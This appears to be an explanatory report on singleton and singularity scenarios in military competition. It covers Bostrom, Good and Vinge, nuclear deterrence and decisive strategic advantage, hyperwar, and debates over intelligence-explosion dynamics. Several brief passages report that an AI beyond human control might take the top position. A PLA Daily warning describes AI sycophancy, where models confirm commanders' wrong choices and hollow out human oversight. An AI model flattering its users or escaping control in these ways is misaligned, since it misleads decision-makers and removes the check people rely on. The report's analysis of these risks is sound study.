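# Singleton and Singularity Scenarios in Military Competition

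## What do singleton and singularity mean in military affairs?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A technological singularity is a period in which machine intelligence drives progress so fast that past experience is no longer a guide. Neither term comes from strategic studies, but one scenario connects them in military affairs. In it, a state, a company or an AI system gets ahead in artificial intelligence, the AI speeds up its own improvement, and the lead grows until no rival can resist. Analysts disagree about whether this could happen, but governments may come to fear it either way, and that fear bears on deterrence, arms racing and the decision to go to war.

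### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined the agency at the top by its ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. In this short note, which a philosophy journal published in 2006, Bostrom wrote up informal remarks he had first published in 2002.

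A singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) that nobody else could threaten or thwart. Bostrom's oddest example is a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can check on one another, the holdouts do better by joining, and eventually everyone joins. If the code is detailed enough to direct the whole world society toward common goals, that society counts as the single "agency", even though it has no leader.

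World government is therefore only one possible type of singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach. A singleton also does not have to run everything. It could contain many independent groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might only guarantee security and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

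Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he saw large dangers in a bad one. His estimate includes peaceful routes and very long periods, so it is weak evidence about conquest in this century. His note covers the military route in only a few lines. An agency that gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its security depends.

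### From the intelligence explosion to the singularity

The argument that AI might give such a lead goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine the last invention that people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's paper came out in 1965. It grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to Good's note on its history, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. Good wanted the machine built soon, writing that human survival "depends on the early construction" of one, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from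 Irving John Good’s*.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its better-known name, the singularity, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) credits the word to John von Neumann, who had spoken of accelerating technology "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, but Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential, whether it came from computers, networks, links between people and machines, or biology. Such an intelligence would speed up progress and produce still more intelligent successors on a shorter timescale, until existing models of the world had to be discarded. Vinge expected this between 2005 and 2030.

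Vinge argued that nobody could stop progress toward the singularity because of military competition. Every advance in automation brings so large an economic and military advantage that a state that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Yet Vinge did not expect any state to win, because he thought a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good, by contrast, had pictured a docile machine. Anyone who imagines a government winning a contest for superintelligence shares Good's assumption, often without arguing for it.

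A singularity might not produce a singleton, since several powers could go through it at about the same time. A singleton could also form slowly through political union, without a singularity. The phrase "battlefield singularity" refers instead to combat that moves too fast for humans to make decisions, regardless of who is winning.

### Deterrence and the language of strategy

A would-be singleton on today's Earth has to deal with nuclear-armed states that practice deterrence, which means dissuading an opponent from attacking by making its expected losses exceed its gains. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. States hide missiles in submarines, move them on trucks and bury them in hardened silos so that no attacker can be sure of destroying them all. When two opponents both have such forces, each can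 destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition called mutual assured destruction. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates its restraining effect on the great powers from the late 1950s. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described nuclear deterrence as a key check on technologically powerful states that want to impose their political preferences on less advanced ones.

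To remove the check, a state would need a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys or disables an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. Strategists call attacks on military forces, as opposed to cities, "counterforce". According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, such a strike must eliminate almost all the silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines, so that too little survives to deter the attacker. Whether any force is safe from this depends on current technology. Many Cold War theorists assumed that a protected force would stay protected because nuclear offence and defence had reached a plateau. In RAND's *Strength, Interest and New Technologies*, an analyst of the period replied that "the plateau was a mirage" and that major changes had been piling up in both offence and defence.

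States can also frighten each other without meaning to. In a security dilemma, the measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Missile defence is the usual example. Its owner may want only protection, but to a rival it looks like a way to strike first and then intercept the few missiles fired in return.

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later, even if the enemy has no plans to attack. A government that watches a rival pull ahead in AI over several years has a motive for this kind of war. Newspapers often confuse it with a preemptive attack, which a state launches because it believes an enemy is about to strike, such as when it expects a missile launch that night.

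### Nanotechnology and the first war scenarios

In the 1990s, writers on nanotechnology began to discuss runaway technology and the nuclear balance together. They were concerned with the assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a 1991 chapter by Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the idea popular, and two co-authors, describes a possible future in which Japan builds the first assembler, Europe follows, and the United States is behind but speeding up. The three have been at peace for years and none seems especially hostile. But military planners have to consider what rivals could do as well as what they intend, and in war games they find more and more ways for a technologically superior power to make "a safe, preemptive move" against all its opponents. (By the usual definitions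 the move would be preventive, since nobody in the story is about to attack.) Defences look possible in principle, but not in time. The scenario is fictional, so it is evidence only that people had noticed the problem, but it clearly illustrates a security dilemma.

Current and former officials took some interest in nanotechnology. Kosal (2010) notes that Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke on nanotechnology and global security at a Foresight conference in 1995. Ibrügger (2005) drafted *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology*, a report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly.

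The most thorough early treatment is *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Cold War theorists considered an arms race unstable if surging ahead of a competitor brings a significant advantage, and a crisis unstable if moving first does. Gubrud argued that self-replicating production would create both kinds of instability. If assemblers copy themselves every fifteen minutes, a state that falls one generation behind faces roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces. A state that starts an hour late is four doublings behind, or sixteen to one, and the gap closes only when the leader runs short of matter and energy.

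Such assemblers do not exist, but Gubrud did not think the argument depended on them. Advanced "artificial general intelligence", by which Gubrud meant AI that could replace people in almost any phase of industrial or military operations, would have much the same effect. People, more than materials, had always limited how much a country could produce and how fast it could develop weapons. They tire, make mistakes and resist being marched into senseless wars. Once machines can run the mines and factories, fly the aircraft and plan the battles, that limit disappears. Gubrud also gave Vinge's singularity a political meaning, using an analogy from physics. As a body falls toward a black hole, tidal forces pull its leading parts away from the rest. Accelerating progress would likewise stretch small differences between nations into large ones and strain any balance between them.

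Gubrud nonetheless thought it implausible that any nation would ever have a large enough lead to establish a singleton on its own. A country that did develop advanced nanotechnology first would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order that kept competitors down. Nuclear weapons would deter it for much of that time, its politicians would probably lack the nerve, and its potential targets would be hurrying to catch up. Gubrud expected several powers to develop the technology at about the same time and feared a war among near-equals. In this argument, fear of one side's dominance was still the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

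### Superiority, unipolarity and decisive strategic advantage

Gubrud's paper also gives an example of ordinary military superiority that falls short of a singleton. In 1991 the United States and its allies beat Iraq with few losses. Iraq was heavily armed, but it was outnumbered, a generation behind in technology and without allies. The coalition had an advantage over a particular opponent in a particular kind of fighting. The same coalition might do much worse against an equal, and its members' home cities remain exposed to anyone with nuclear missiles.

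Unipolarity means a world with one strongest state among several independent ones. Gubrud observed in 1997 that the United States spent nearly as much on its military as the rest of the world combined, and most countries followed its lead on intervention. But Russia kept its nuclear arsenal, other governments objected to the American policy of isolating "rogue" states, and Gubrud expected them all to keep modernising their forces, if slowly. The United States could not set their taxes, redraw their borders or prevent a challenger from rising. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the hopeful version of AI dominance an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand. Even that would be unipolarity, however long it lasted, unless the leader could stop every challenger.

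International relations scholars would describe the difference in terms of anarchy, by which they mean only that no authority stands above the states. Unipolarity leaves anarchy in place. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that a decisive advantage through superintelligence could replace it with hierarchy. They add that an AI beyond human control might itself end up at the top, a worry they share with Vinge.

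A position from which someone could make that change is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) follows Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in defining it as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The holder might never use this advantage, so it can exist in a world that is not a singleton. The lead required also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

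Authors define the term differently, which causes some of their disagreements. Pimpale counts a state as having the advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also require that the state can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. A state that could disarm everyone for only eighteen months, until its rivals rebuilt, would meet Pimpale's definition but not Patell and Guest's. The rest of this report uses Bostrom's meaning and treats lasting control as a separate condition.

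### The six links

For an AI lead to end in a singleton by the military route, six things have to happen:

1. One actor gets a lead in AI.
2. The lead grows, or at least does not close.
3. The leader converts it into military power.
4. The leader escapes nuclear retaliation.
5. The leader decides to use its advantage.
6. Its control lasts.

A country may not gain a lead over its rivals, because several may reach the same capability at about the same time, as Gubrud expected with assemblers. Patell and Guest think that the United States has some chance of reaching it well before others and that a small early lead might compound, but Rendall and colleagues report the contrary view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Turning a capability into military power is slower than inventing it, because even brilliant designs must go through procurement and production. Patell and Guest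 mention AI-designed "wonder weapons" and devastating cyberattacks as possible results, but call such capabilities speculative.

Nuclear retaliation looks like the hardest condition of the six. The leader must reduce the harm it expects from a retaliatory attack below a disastrous level, and Patell and Guest stress that this requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's attempt to do this.

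A leader that could win might still hold back. Gubrud doubted that politicians in a democracy would start an unprovoked war, even against a large country that had already lost its nuclear weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a country or company might turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, and Bostrom thought that surveillance and similar technologies might make a singleton stable forever. However, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* questions whether the winner of an AI race could keep its own state stable.

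The chain is only as likely as all its links together. In symbols, the probability of the whole is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆,

where each p is the probability of that link given that the earlier ones have held. If every link has a 90% chance, the chain has about 53%. At 80% each it has about 26%, and at 50% each less than 2%. These figures are arithmetic and not estimates of anything, but they show how a story can be plausible at every step and improbable as a whole.

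The condition "given that the earlier ones have held" matters just as much, and it raises the estimate, because the links are not independent. Someone might put the chance of turning an AI lead into overwhelming military power at 30% in general but at 80% after a full intelligence explosion. If the lead came from such an explosion, the product should use the 80% figure. Multiplying six unconditional estimates would make the scenario look less likely than it is. The product also leaves out some routes to a singleton. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two that don't require a disarming strike: an economy that outgrows all the others, and a leader that uses temporary influence to write international rules in its own favour.

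A laggard, the state behind in AI capability, has to judge the chain from outside and before it is complete. Patell and Guest write that it may be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the US government would want to use it to threaten other countries' survival. Doubt about any of these makes the laggard easier to reassure. But a government that thinks its existence is at stake may not wait to be sure, and Patell and Guest warn that it could accept even a risk of nuclear war to stop the leader in time.

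## What happens if combat outpaces human decisions?

None of the six links depends on how fast a battle moves, but military writers often use "singularity" to mean only the point at which machines set the pace of combat and people can no longer keep up. The idea appeared in Chinese military writing in 2016, and a year later two Americans described much the same thing as "hyperwar".

### Battlefield singularity and hyperwar

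*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese-language sources on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), cites a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. Chen expected AI and closer integration of people and machines to keep speeding up operations until the human mind could not keep pace. Commanders would then have to move from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to being "on the loop", where they keep ultimate authority but take no part in individual combat decisions. Machines would do most of the fighting, and people would plan and administer.

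Chen's forecast is part of broader Chinese thinking about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI becomes as important as information technology is in today's "informatized" warfare. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, most Chinese writers do not define the term explicitly, but they describe a new stage of war that is based on AI and autonomy and combines human and machine intelligence.

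Much of the early excitement came from the Go match in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, in the same month as Chen's article. The PLA held high-level seminars on the match, and one Chinese commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. But Go is a poor guide to tempo, because the players take turns, so a faster thinker gains little, and both can see the whole board. Kania found no formal PLA strategy for AI in 2017 and doubted that its officers agreed about taking humans out of decisions. Some of them predicted a battlefield singularity, but it was not doctrine.

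General John R. Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain set out the American version in "On Hyperwar" (U.S. Naval Institute, 2017). They defined hyperwar as conflict with almost no human decision-making in the OODA loop, the military's name for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Besides greater speed, they expected machines to be able to mass scattered weapons on one point and disperse them again before the enemy reacted, so a small force might beat a large one piece by piece. Every aircraft could also immediately receive whatever another aircraft's software had learned. Allen and Husain concluded that the side with more autonomy would have the decisive advantage.

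They illustrated the argument with a fictional story. In 2018, a cyberattack blinds a US destroyer and a drone swarm cripples it within minutes. In 2027, a destroyer with AI defences survives a similar attack, and its captain reflects that human decisions nearly lost the ship. The story shows what the two men had in mind, but not whether it would work. It is also a slightly odd example of hyperwar, because the captain still launches the defensive swarm by hand.

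### Why each side would delegate

The argument for handing over decisions starts from the length of one engagement. It can be written as

T = s + d + a,

where s is the time needed to sense and identify a target, d the time to decide, and a the time for the weapon to reach it. Suppose sensing takes 10 seconds, a human decision 30 and the interceptor's flight 10, for a total of 50. If better software cuts sensing to one second, the total falls to 41 seconds, and the human now accounts for almost three quarters of it. A machine that decides in one second would bring the total down to 12. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Every other step that a military automates makes the remaining human look more like the bottleneck.

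An opponent that needs 12 seconds per engagement can complete more than three in the time a side that needs 41 seconds completes one. Kania wrote in an earlier article, *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), that at machine speed a human in the loop could become a liability. Both sides might prefer to keep people in charge and still hand decisions to machines, since each does worst if it alone keeps them there. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that the former deputy defence secretary Bob Work used to ask how the United States should respond if competitors hand decisions to machines that decide badly but faster.

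Besides speeding up decisions, delegating them to machines lets each person operate more drones. A force that flies 10,000 drones by remote control needs about 10,000 pilots. If one person can launch a swarm of 100 and give it a task, the supply of drones, not pilots, limits the size of the force.

In some cases, the answer to Work's question is to stay slow. Firing quickly at the wrong aircraft is worse than deciding late. Scharre expects autonomous systems to do worse in war than in peacetime tests, because nobody knows beforehand what the enemy will do and these systems tend to fail badly in unfamiliar situations. So the pressure to delegate decisions to machines should be strongest where delay is nearly always fatal, as in missile defence, and weaker where a mistake could start or widen a war.

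### Flash war

Once both sides have delegated decisions to machines, the machines respond to each other, and neither side has been able to test the combination. Stock markets had this problem in 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another in a "flash crash" that caused about $1 trillion in losses, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Exchanges then adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre warned of a "flash war" and pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers.

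Two fleets of autonomous vessels might shadow each other during a crisis. If one boat swerves to avoid a collision, the other side's software could classify the swerve as an attack run and fire. The first fleet's defences would then fire back, and both networks would alert everything in range. Human crews in this position can work with vague orders, such as to defend themselves but not start a war. Scharre is not confident that AI systems would understand the consequences of such orders in the same way.

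The analogy with markets is imperfect, because combat is harder to control than trading in some ways and easier in others. An exchange can stop trading for everyone and even cancel trades, but no one can reverse the sinking of a ship. However, an algorithm can place thousands of orders at almost no cost, while weapons take time to arrive and eventually run out. An accidental clash at sea might therefore end, or at least pause, before it became a war, though a pause helps only if people still have the authority to order the next round of attacks.

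No flash war has happened. The 2003 friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air defence system, which Scharre mentions, were failures of one side's automation, not a spiral between two automated forces. The case for flash war rests on the market analogy and on the difficulty of predicting how complex systems interact. These are good reasons to treat it as a serious risk, but they give no basis for estimating how likely it is.

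### What faster decisions cannot speed up

Automating a decision shortens a war only if people were waiting for the decision. Scharre's rough times for different kinds of military action suggest how much this varies:

| Activity | Time it takes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber conflict | Seconds for some attacks, minutes for an exchange | Decisions |
| Passing target data from a satellite to artillery | Hours now, perhaps minutes later | Staff work and communications |
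| Missile exchange | Perhaps 20 minutes for one attack, several hours for the exchange | Flight time |
| Ground invasion | Days to weeks | Movement and supply |

If a staff takes two hours to send a brigade on a two-day march, an instant decision saves two hours out of fifty, or 4%. Better algorithms might choose a better route or target, which could matter a great deal, but that advantage would come from the quality of the decision rather than its speed.

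Allen and Husain are least convincing on supply. They wrote that autonomous weapons would need mainly energy and ammunition, which would greatly simplify logistics. Scharre agrees that software costs almost nothing to copy, but somebody still has to build the drones, carry them to the front and maintain them. A swarm that fights a hundred times faster also uses up ammunition a hundred times faster, so faster combat makes production more important.

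The war in Ukraine shows that fast engagements do not always make for a fast war. Both sides use drones to watch the front so closely that neither can easily gather troops for an assault without being seen. Scharre thinks this is one reason the lines have barely moved. Much of the outcome depends on which side can bear losses for longer.

### How much have armed forces handed over?

Armed forces have mostly delegated narrow tasks to machines. Since at least the 1980s, warships and air defence units have had automatic modes that can shoot down incoming missiles without a separate human decision for each shot, though crews have seldom used them in war. In Ukraine, Scharre said, the two sides had tens of thousands of drones at the front, but people remotely controlled most of them and the drones did not cooperate with one another. Senior American officers often say that they want a human in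 the loop, but official US policy does not require one. The United States also used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, though helping with planning is far from deciding whom to attack.

Some American proposals would vary the human role instead of fixing it. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), a personal essay by a fellow at the US National Defense University, suggested that authority should shift along the loop as tempo and the risk of escalation change. But a fast crisis raises both, and the tempo is a reason to let the machines act while the risk of escalation is a reason to make them wait.

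In public, the PLA insists that commanders decide. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles from PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission. The number stating outright that a human commander has the last word when AI is used in operations rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI grew more slowly over the same period, rising 2.6-fold from 967 articles to 2,513. As recently as 3 December 2026, PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), an article on how commanders should meet the challenge of algorithms, credited machines with speed and pattern recognition but reserved value judgments and ultimate responsibility for people.

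Lim counted keywords in an official newspaper, which prints what the institution authorises, so the figures show a public commitment, not what officers believe or what their software does. Other Chinese military writing leans towards automation. In August 2026 Сизов reported that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, had urged the PLA to use AI to automate decisions in real time.

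The PLA's internal politics could make it more or less willing to let machines make combat decisions. Kania noted in 2017 that its leaders dislike delegating to subordinates and sometimes bypass several levels of command to direct a unit themselves. Such leaders might refuse to trust a machine, or might welcome one as a way around officers they trust even less. Lim thinks Xi Jinping's purges make the second response more likely. By January 2026, five of the six members Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone, including the last two with substantial operational experience.

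*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) described AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant goal for the PLA because of political risk, unreliable systems and a lack of trustworthy data and talent. The PLA's "War Skull" wargaming system reached its second generation in 2020, but Defense One (2025) reported that its value in real combat remained uncertain.

The person who gives the final order may also have less control than the doctrine implies. In June 2026 PLA Daily warned of "AI sycophancy", in which models tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly wrong. Liu reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the newspaper was concerned such a system could distort assessments, leave out alternatives and confirm a choice the commander had already made. The commander would still give the order,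 and the PLA could truthfully report that a person had decided, but the human check would have stopped working, whatever the pace of combat.

Scharre thought something close to hyperwar might be 30 or 40 years away on land, at sea and in the air, and much nearer in cyberspace. Scharre considers adoption by militaries the biggest barrier, so faster progress in AI would shorten these timelines less than one might expect. Procurement is slow, and armed forces need years of experiment to learn what a new weapon is good for. A major war could speed this up considerably, because militaries would quickly see which side's methods worked.

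### Speed without a dominant power

Two evenly matched countries could reach a battlefield singularity together. Each would have automated because the other did, neither could follow the fighting in real time, and the balance of power between them might be unchanged. Near-equals may even have the most reason to speed up their decisions, because a country with an overwhelming lead can accept the delay of keeping people in charge. A singleton could also form peacefully, without fast combat.

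Speed could still favour one side if only that side had automated well and the fast part of the war decided the outcome of the slower part. A cyberattack might blind the defender's sensors, or an opening salvo might crater runways before aircraft could take off, as US planners expect China to attempt in a war over Taiwan. Scharre can imagine a missile exchange that leaves one side with a dominant advantage within ten hours. To make that advantage last, the winner would need enough weapons and troops to exploit it before the loser recovered or copied its methods.

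Cheap autonomous systems may also help the weaker side. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions, which largely neutralised the Black Sea Fleet. A country that wins a conventional battle quickly also still has to deal with any nuclear weapons the loser has left.

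## Can a lead in AI grow instead of closing?

Technological leads usually close. Rivals buy the product, hire the engineers, steal the plans or work out the idea for themselves. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Anyone who expects an AI lead to end in a singleton has to explain why this one would last. They usually argue that AI can do research on AI, so the developer with the best system would also have the best researchers and might pull further ahead every month.

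### The condition for accelerating progress

If AI does all the research needed to improve AI, whether progress speeds up depends on how much a doubling of research effort increases AI capability. If capability more than doubles, the next round begins with more than twice as much research labour and takes less time than the last. If capability less than doubles, progress slows because each round takes longer than the one before.

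The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual equation for this feedback:

dA/dt = kAʳ

A is a measure of AI capability and t is time, so dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

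A model from the economics of research shows what determines r when the amount of computing power is fixed:

r = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how much research gains from extra researchers. It is at most 1, because people working on the same problem at once duplicate each other's efforts. β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. In this model, doubling research effort eventually doubles capability λ/β times, so the verbal condition and the equation have the same threshold.

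If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, each doubling of effort yields 1.2 doublings of capability, and r is 1.1. That is above the threshold, but each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the eleventh takes three. If r were 0.9, the eleventh would take a year. A loop can therefore accelerate without exploding, at least for several years.

"Capability" in this model means efficiency, which is the amount of AI labour a developer gets from a given stock of chips. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the quantity of labour, not in intelligence. The model might understate what happens, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

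### How likely is acceleration?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, distinguished three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. AI can improve its own software, design better chips, and use robots to build more chip factories. They measured the room for growth in effective compute, where halving the calculations a model needs for the same result counts as doubling computing power.

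| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

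They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three, but called these numbers very rough. The even odds for software rest on Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimate that each doubling of research input yields 1.2 doublings of output. The estimate's range is 0.4 to 3.6, so the data are compatible with a loop that fizzles out and with one that accelerates very quickly. The odds also leave out regulation and conflict, which is a large omission when studying a military contest.

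The loop most likely to accelerate, which runs on chip production, is also the slowest and the hardest for one country to keep to itself. It needs mines, power stations and factories, and Davidson and colleagues expect it to involve many countries, including China and the Gulf states. A software explosion could leave one actor far ahead because it could take place inside one company's data centres, probably American ones. The software loop has roughly even odds of accelerating, before allowing for human obstacles.

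Ord points out that progress comes in rounds, which the smooth equation leaves out. Each round takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years, then, running twice as fast, do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. They reach infinite speed after four years, but only because the rounds shrink toward zero length. If no round can take less than, say, a week, only a finite number of rounds fit before any date, and capability stays finite however much each round adds.

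Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. A developer can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. Ord favours a picture in which research speeds up from a human to a machine pace, follows a fast but steady exponential, and then plateaus. Progress would never become infinite, but it could still be very fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and it never sped up again, each year would still bring a decade of ordinary progress. Ord warns that this kind of speed-up would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind.

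### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth to continue. He doubts the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

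Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, from 1971 to 2014 only by vastly increasing their spending, because research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, since the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

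Bottlenecks are another reason. If AI can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Hardware progress is also limited because chips overheat, factories cost billions and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have tended to produce only roughly linear gains in performance.

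The last of these is weaker than it looks. As Ord explains, chess and Go ratings are logarithms of a player's odds of winning, so when a player's rating rises steadily, their odds improve exponentially. The same progress is therefore linear in ratings and exponential in odds, and neither measures how much better a system has become at research.

The argument about ideas is more serious, but models of the intelligence explosion already include it as β. The disagreement is about whether β is larger than λ over a long stretch of progress. Thorstad objects that a high rate of return at one moment is no evidence that the rate will stay high, and Ord agrees that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The estimate of 1.2 doublings is one such measurement.

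Thorstad also grants that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. His case is strong against the prospect of a machine as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice, but a military lead might require a much smaller advantage.

### What six months could be worth

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it reaches a threshold at which AI makes its research ten times as fast. The laggard, still working at the ordinary pace, reaches the same threshold six months later. By then the leader has made as much progress as it would ordinarily make in 60 months (6 × 10), or five years. If the laggard's spies have cut the gap to one month, the leader gains only ten months of ordinary progress. In general, the leader's gain is the gap in time multiplied by the speed-up.

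The laggard's research now speeds up tenfold too, so it stays five years of ordinary progress behind but can cover that distance in six months. The leader is still six months ahead, though those months now represent ten times as much progress as before. If both continue to accelerate in the same way, the gap in progress keeps growing. At twenty times the ordinary pace, a six-month lead equals ten years of ordinary progress. But the leader still has only six months to use a discovery before the laggard makes it too, and factories may not be able to produce a new weapon in that time.

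Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people on most tasks. One reason to expect such a speed-up is that AI's total cognitive labour was growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025. But a general acceleration helps everybody, so it produces a lead only if someone gets it first and can keep the results private.

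### Does a fast takeoff leave one project alone?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared when different countries acquired fission and fusion bombs, satellites, long-range missiles and similar technologies. The runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. The United States, for instance, put a satellite into orbit about four months after the Soviet Union.

Bostrom compared these lags with the length of the "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. If it lasts months or years, either could happen. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the takeoff would last years or less. In one of his models, which Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows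 a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

The case for a single winner is clearest for the fastest takeoff, which now looks the least plausible. Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff of hours or days very unlikely, because developers have a limited supply of chips and need about three months to train a new model. They say it would take months even under very aggressive assumptions. That is in the same range as Bostrom's historical lags, so whether there is a single winner also depends heavily on how easily rivals can copy the leader.

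According to Wu's (2022) student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Bostrom argued that a rival that copies the leader's better method still needs time to switch to it, even if it watches the leader closely. Wu replies that the rival needs only enough of the new technology to block an attempt at domination, and that this usually takes less time to acquire than the means to dominate.

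### Diffusion, spies and slow takeoffs

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that AI projects would not develop in isolation. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he described innovation as a stream of mostly small improvements from many sources. Projects buy, sell and copy these improvements, so most of what any project knows comes from outside, and a project that cuts itself off loses more than it gains. On this view, a single team could outgrow the world only if it produced more useful ideas than everyone else combined. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives electricity as an example. Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. The comparison assumes that AI is an ordinary transformative technology, but AI could do research that improves AI, while electricity could not improve itself.

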